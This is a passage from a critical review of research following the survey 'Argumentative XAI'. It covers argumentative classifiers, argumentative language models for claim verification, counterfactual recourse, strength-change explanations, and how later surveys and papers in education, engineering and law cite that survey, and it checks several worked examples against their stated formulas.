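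In the survey's terms, the classifier is intrinsic because the argument graph determines the prediction, but a reader may see only part of that graph. In the paper's example, which explains why a CIFAR-10 photo was classified as a ship, the graph leaves out eight of the ten classes and all links with a weight of 0.25 or less. It shows that the system treated all but one of the trucks as irrelevant, but not which visual features led to this, because neural networks set the weights.

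These classifiers address the shortage the survey identified. Deep Arguing performs nearly as well as ordinary networks on most of these benchmarks, but Gould and Toni have not yet tried it in high-stakes fields such as healthcare.

### Language models that generate arguments

The 2021 roadmap did not mention large language models. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, used these models to check whether claims are true. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, then rates the strength of each. A fixed formula combines the ratings, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

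The formula first combines the supporters' strengths *v* into one number, *s* = 1 − ∏(1 − *v*), and does the same with the attackers' strengths to get *a*. If *s* is larger, the claim's strength rises from its initial value *v*₀ to *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*s* − *a*). If *a* is larger, it falls to *v*₀ − *v*₀(*a* − *s*).

One test claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model answered "false" when asked directly and when told to reason step by step. In the argumentative version, it rated the supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, at 0.85 and the opposing argument, which cited a lack of precise historical records, at 0.70. With a neutral starting value of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, or "true". The paper reports 0.75, which under this formula requires a starting value of about 0.71. Most of the final score would then come from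 the initial rating rather than the arguments.

A user who thinks that missing records are no evidence against the claim can set that argument's strength to 0. From the neutral starting value, the result then rises to 0.925. Freedman and colleagues present this ability to contest an output as a formal guarantee that changes will have a measurable effect, but the formula allows exceptions. If one attacker already has strength 1, changing another makes no difference, because *a* is 1 either way.

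The researchers compared four versions of the method with two kinds of direct prompting and with step-by-step reasoning, using claims adapted from three question-answering datasets. Accuracy was comparable, so the method's benefit is that people can inspect and correct its verdict. The explanation shows exactly how the verdict was calculated from the arguments and ratings, but not why the language model produced them.

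### Counterfactuals as arguments

The last item on the roadmap concerned two existing kinds of explanation, logic-based and counterfactual. Logic-based explanations derive reasons for a model's output from a logical representation of the model. Counterfactual explanations identify changes to the input that would have changed the output, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. Čyras and colleagues suggested that explanation by change, which alters an argumentation framework to reverse a result, could help with counterfactuals. Two later studies address counterfactuals, but neither covers logic-based explanations.

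In *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) considered a bank with several equally accurate models that disagree about an applicant. If the bank follows the majority, a counterfactual (a change to the application that would satisfy one model) may still fail with another. Their method treats each model and each counterfactual as an argument. Models that give different answers attack each other, as do models and the counterfactuals that fail on them. Each model and its own counterfactual support each other. User preferences between models can remove some of these attacks. The method then selects the largest set of arguments that is free of conflict and defends itself.

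The researchers tested it on data about loans, reoffending and credit risk. For each dataset they trained 150 small neural networks and drew groups of 10, 20 or 30. One baseline followed the majority and kept all its counterfactuals, but in nearly every case some of them failed on other models in the group. A stricter baseline kept only counterfactuals that worked on every model in the majority, and for up to 70% of inputs it found none. The main version of the argumentative method always returned at least one counterfactual that worked on every selected model.

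The drawback of this guarantee is that the method can overrule the majority of models. Suppose three models would accept an applicant and two would reject them. If the three accepting models' counterfactuals fail on each other's models, while those of the two rejecting models agree, the largest compatible set contains the two rejecting models. The applicant is then refused and given consistent advice on what to change.

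In the experiments, overruling the majority usually had little effect on accuracy. The largest loss was on the credit data with 30 models, where accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 70.9% for majority voting. Setting the method to prefer accurate models raised its accuracy to 71.0%, but the researchers had ranked the models on the same test data they used to measure the result.

Jiang and colleagues turned counterfactuals into arguments, as the survey had proposed, but they used argumentation only to select among counterfactuals that a separate algorithm generated. They left explaining that selection to future work.

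*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the survey's suggestion. Its explanations are changes to arguments' initial strengths that would produce a desired ranking. In a loan decision, for example, "reject" might start at 5 and "accept" at 1, with a third argument of strength 1 that supports acceptance and attacks rejection. Under a simple semantics that adds the strengths of supporters and subtracts those of attackers, "reject" ends at 4 and "accept" at 2. Raising the third argument's strength to just over 2 puts "accept" ahead. The best explanation has the smallest total change, Σ|new strength − old strength|.

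No such change exists if two arguments are in the wrong order and none of the arguments that may change can affect either of them. To search for a solution, the researchers used an algorithm that makes a tiny change to each adjustable strength, measures how much closer the ranking comes to the desired one, and moves all the strengths in the direction that helps. It stops after 100 rounds.

They tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs with layers like those of a neural network, using 100 graphs of each size. This is how often it found the desired ranking:

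| Arguments in the graph | Arguments to rank | Only first layer adjustable | Only middle layers adjustable | All layers adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 64 | 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 99 | 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 104 | 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

Unsurprisingly, the algorithm succeeded almost every time when it could adjust all layers, because it could then change the strengths of the ranked arguments directly. It almost always failed when it could change only the first layer. This case is the closest to an ordinary counterfactual, since the first layer corresponds to a neural network's inputs. The algorithm may have failed because no solution existed, because 100 rounds were too few, or because the search got stuck.

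Kampik and colleagues described their work as an extension of argumentative XAI and cited the survey. They left large graphs, graphs with cycles and real-world data to future research.

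## How later authors have used and cited the survey

Most of the later papers discussed here cite "Argumentative XAI: A Survey" as an overview of the field, and only one clearly applies its classification. A search found no reliable current citation counts for the survey or its closest counterpart.

### Other surveys of the same field

*Argumentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, 2021) covers much of the same material for readers who start from a practical problem. It groups studies by task (making a decision, justifying an opinion or holding a dialogue) and by application domain, including medicine, law, security, robotics and the Semantic Web (web data structured so that machines can interpret it). A separate section covers machine learning. Čyras and colleagues called this survey "orthogonal" to their own.

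A team building hospital software would find more of the earlier medical systems in the survey by Vassiliades and colleagues than in the one by Čyras and colleagues. The journal version, *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), cites work on clinical decision support, firewall configuration, human-robot teams and cases at the European Court of Human Rights. It also cites a paper on conflicting clinical guidelines that Čyras co-wrote but that his own survey omits. To find out whether an explanation matches a system exactly, the team would need the classification by Čyras and colleagues, because sorting by domain groups exact and approximate explanations together.

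The two surveys also seem to draw on rather different literature. *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* cites three of the 12 works in the catalogue by Čyras and colleagues whose first authors' surnames begin with A to F. The nine missing works include the film recommender by Briguez and colleagues, the scheduling method and the PageRank method. Timing may explain some of the gaps, since three of the nine date from 2020 or 2021.

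Vassiliades and colleagues explain some concepts that the shorter survey only mentions, such as what it means for an argument *A* to support an argument *B*. Under deductive support, anyone who accepts *A* must accept *B*, while under necessary support, anyone who accepts *B* must accept *A*. For example, a valid prescription is necessary support for dispensing a drug, because the pharmacist may not dispense it without one. It is not deductive support, because the drug may still be unsafe for the patient. A program that confuses the two will accept the wrong arguments.

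They also repeat a distinction from a 2005 survey of case-based reasoning, between explaining how a system reached an answer and explaining why the answer is good. The scheduling method explains only why an answer is good.

Čyras and colleagues were more cautious about the benefits to users than Vassiliades and colleagues, who wrote that argumentative explanations make a system "friendlier and more trustworthy to the user". Vassiliades and colleagues also treated the number and variety of existing systems as proof of argumentation's importance to XAI. Those systems show that researchers are interested, but they don't show whether users benefit.

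Part of the 2021 classification had a precedent in a 2016 survey by Cocarascu and Toni. According to Vassiliades and colleagues, that survey sorted uses of argumentation in machine learning by the learning model, the arguments, the framework and the semantics. The 2021 survey covers many other kinds of system and adds the division into intrinsic, complete and approximate explanations.

*A Little of That Human Touch* (Rago, 2024), a third and more specialised overview, lists both 2021 surveys beside *Argumentative explanation for deep learning*, a six-page conference paper by Guo and colleagues from 2023. The 2021 catalogue contains only two works that explain neural networks. Rago found that most later work on neural networks still concerned two older designs, multi-layer perceptrons and convolutional networks. He knew of no argumentative representation of the transformer, the design behind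 large language models.

### Use by the survey's own authors

The clearest use of the classification is in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Rago and Toni co-wrote. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Tim Miller, who did not work on the survey. Miller suggested that an AI system should present several hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one answer. The position paper proposes representing the hypotheses and evidence as arguments in a quantitative bipolar framework whose links also have weights. A semantics then computes the strength of each hypothesis and ranks the hypotheses.

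In the paper's medical illustration, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add evidence, and the system recalculates the ranking.

Yin and colleagues place this approach in the survey's intrinsic category and argue that its explanations are therefore faithful by definition. The explanations are faithful to the calculation, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes the arguments, links and weights are already correct, and that extracting them reliably is a major difficulty. If a link between a symptom and a diagnosis is wrong, the explanation will accurately describe how a bad ranking was calculated.

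Rago cited the survey only as one of three overviews for further reading. His own account divides the work into extracting an argumentation framework from an AI model and then generating an explanation from that framework. This covers post-hoc explanations but not intrinsic ones, where there is nothing to extract.

He also reports user studies that his group published in 2021. People understood and trusted a film recommender more after receiving an explanation from it, whether as text, a table or a conversation, but they differed over which format they preferred. He still lists testing the claimed benefits on users among the field's remaining challenges.

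Čyras and Rago have also helped organise ArgXAI, a workshop on argumentation for explainable AI that met in 2022, 2024 and 2025. At the 2022 meeting, Čyras, Kampik and Weng presented a paper on dispute trees for quantitative frameworks. Rago cites that paper for formalising the principle that an explanation should contain only relevant arguments, which is the kind of work on properties that the survey had called for. The workshops are a sign that specialists are still interested in the topic, but Čyras and Rago's involvement in both is not evidence that the survey led to the workshops.

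### Readers in education, engineering and law

Authors who work on educational software, engineering simulations and law have also cited the survey. The three papers below, all from outside the survey's group, summarise it in a few sentences but organise their own material differently. None criticises it.

In *Teach Me How to Improve My Argumentation Skills*, Guerraoui, Reisert and colleagues (2023) review software that gives students feedback on their arguments. They restate the survey's division between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations, mention three of its forms of explanation and call its roadmap "an essential part" of the work. Their own classification instead covers how detailed the feedback is, how the software displays it, whom the student can interact with and whether the feedback suits the student's background.

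The survey's explanation types would not have helped much here, because they indicate how closely an explanation matches a system, while a student with a low mark needs to know what is wrong with the argument and why. Guerraoui and colleagues describe the two reviews as opposites, since one is about using arguments to explain AI and the other is about argumentation software that itself needs to explain more. They criticise Vassiliades and colleagues for rarely discussing frameworks that include commonsense knowledge and different kinds of attack.

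In 2024, Rago called engineering "fertile but somewhat untouched ground" for explainable AI. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) brought argumentative explanations to engineers' attention. Surrogate models are fast approximations of slow computer simulations, such as those of air flowing over a wing. They let engineers test many more designs, but engineers often cannot see why a surrogate predicts what it does.

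Palar and colleagues divide argumentative methods into the same three types as the survey and, like the survey, note that many methods mix them. However, they credit the division to *Towards artificial argumentation*, a 2017 article by Atkinson, Baroni and others, and cite the survey only in the next sentence, for the variety of methods it covers. The reference to the 2017 article may be misplaced, because in the survey Čyras and colleagues present the three types as their own division and do not cite that article, although Baroni co-wrote both papers.

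The survey had little practical influence on the engineering review by Palar and colleagues. They think argumentation suits agent-based simulations, in which many simulated individuals follow explicit rules, and engineering models that need certification. But they do not sort methods into the survey's three types, and for diagnosing engineering models they recommend attribution methods, particularly SHAP, which the survey had excluded.

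Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, compare explanations based on examples, rules, both, or arguments. They favour arguments because people affected by a legal decision must be able to challenge it. In their only sentence on the survey, they credit it with showing how argumentation can provide an interface for "contestable, user-centered explanations". This goes beyond the survey, which does not discuss how people might contest a decision. Contestability was more prominent in later work, such as the claim-checking system by Freedman and colleagues.

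Prajescu and Confalonieri apply the kinds of framework the survey catalogued. In one invented case, which they model as one of Dung's abstract frameworks, a publisher called Hero accuses a blogger called Bob of breaching copyright by quoting a new book. The first two columns below list the arguments and attacks, and the last gives the result of applying Dung's definitions to them.

| Argument | Attacked by | Accepted? |
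|---|---|---|
| H1: Bob used the excerpts unlawfully | B1, B2, B3 | No |
| H2: The excerpts revealed the main plot points | – | Yes |
| H3: The article discouraged people from buying the book | B4 | Yes |
| H4: The article reduced sales | – | Yes |
| H5: Bob earned money from advertisements on his blog | – | Yes |
| B1: Bob used the excerpts lawfully | H1, H3 | No |
| B2: Bob named the book and its author | – | Yes |
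| B3: Bob quoted briefly, for criticism | H2 | No |
| B4: Bob had no commercial aim | H4, H5 | No |

The paper reports that the preferred semantics accepts H1 to H5 and that the publisher therefore wins. This does not follow from the listed attacks. B2 attacks H1 and nothing attacks B2, so no admissible set can contain H1. The grounded extension is {B2, H2, H3, H4, H5}, which contains neither side's main claim. It attacks every argument outside it, so it is also the only preferred extension.

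The mistake is easy to find because the paper states its arguments, attacks and semantics. The example also shows why the choice of framework matters. Under Italian law as the paper describes it, a writer may quote a work if they name the source and quote for discussion or criticism. Bob's defence therefore needs both B2 and B3, but in Dung's framework each attacks H1 separately, so B2 alone can defeat H1.

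An abstract dialectical framework could express the legal rule correctly. H1's acceptance condition would be that B1 is out and that B2 and B3 are not both in. The other attacks would be unchanged, so H2 still defeats B3 and H3 still defeats B1. H1 is therefore accepted, and the publisher wins after all.
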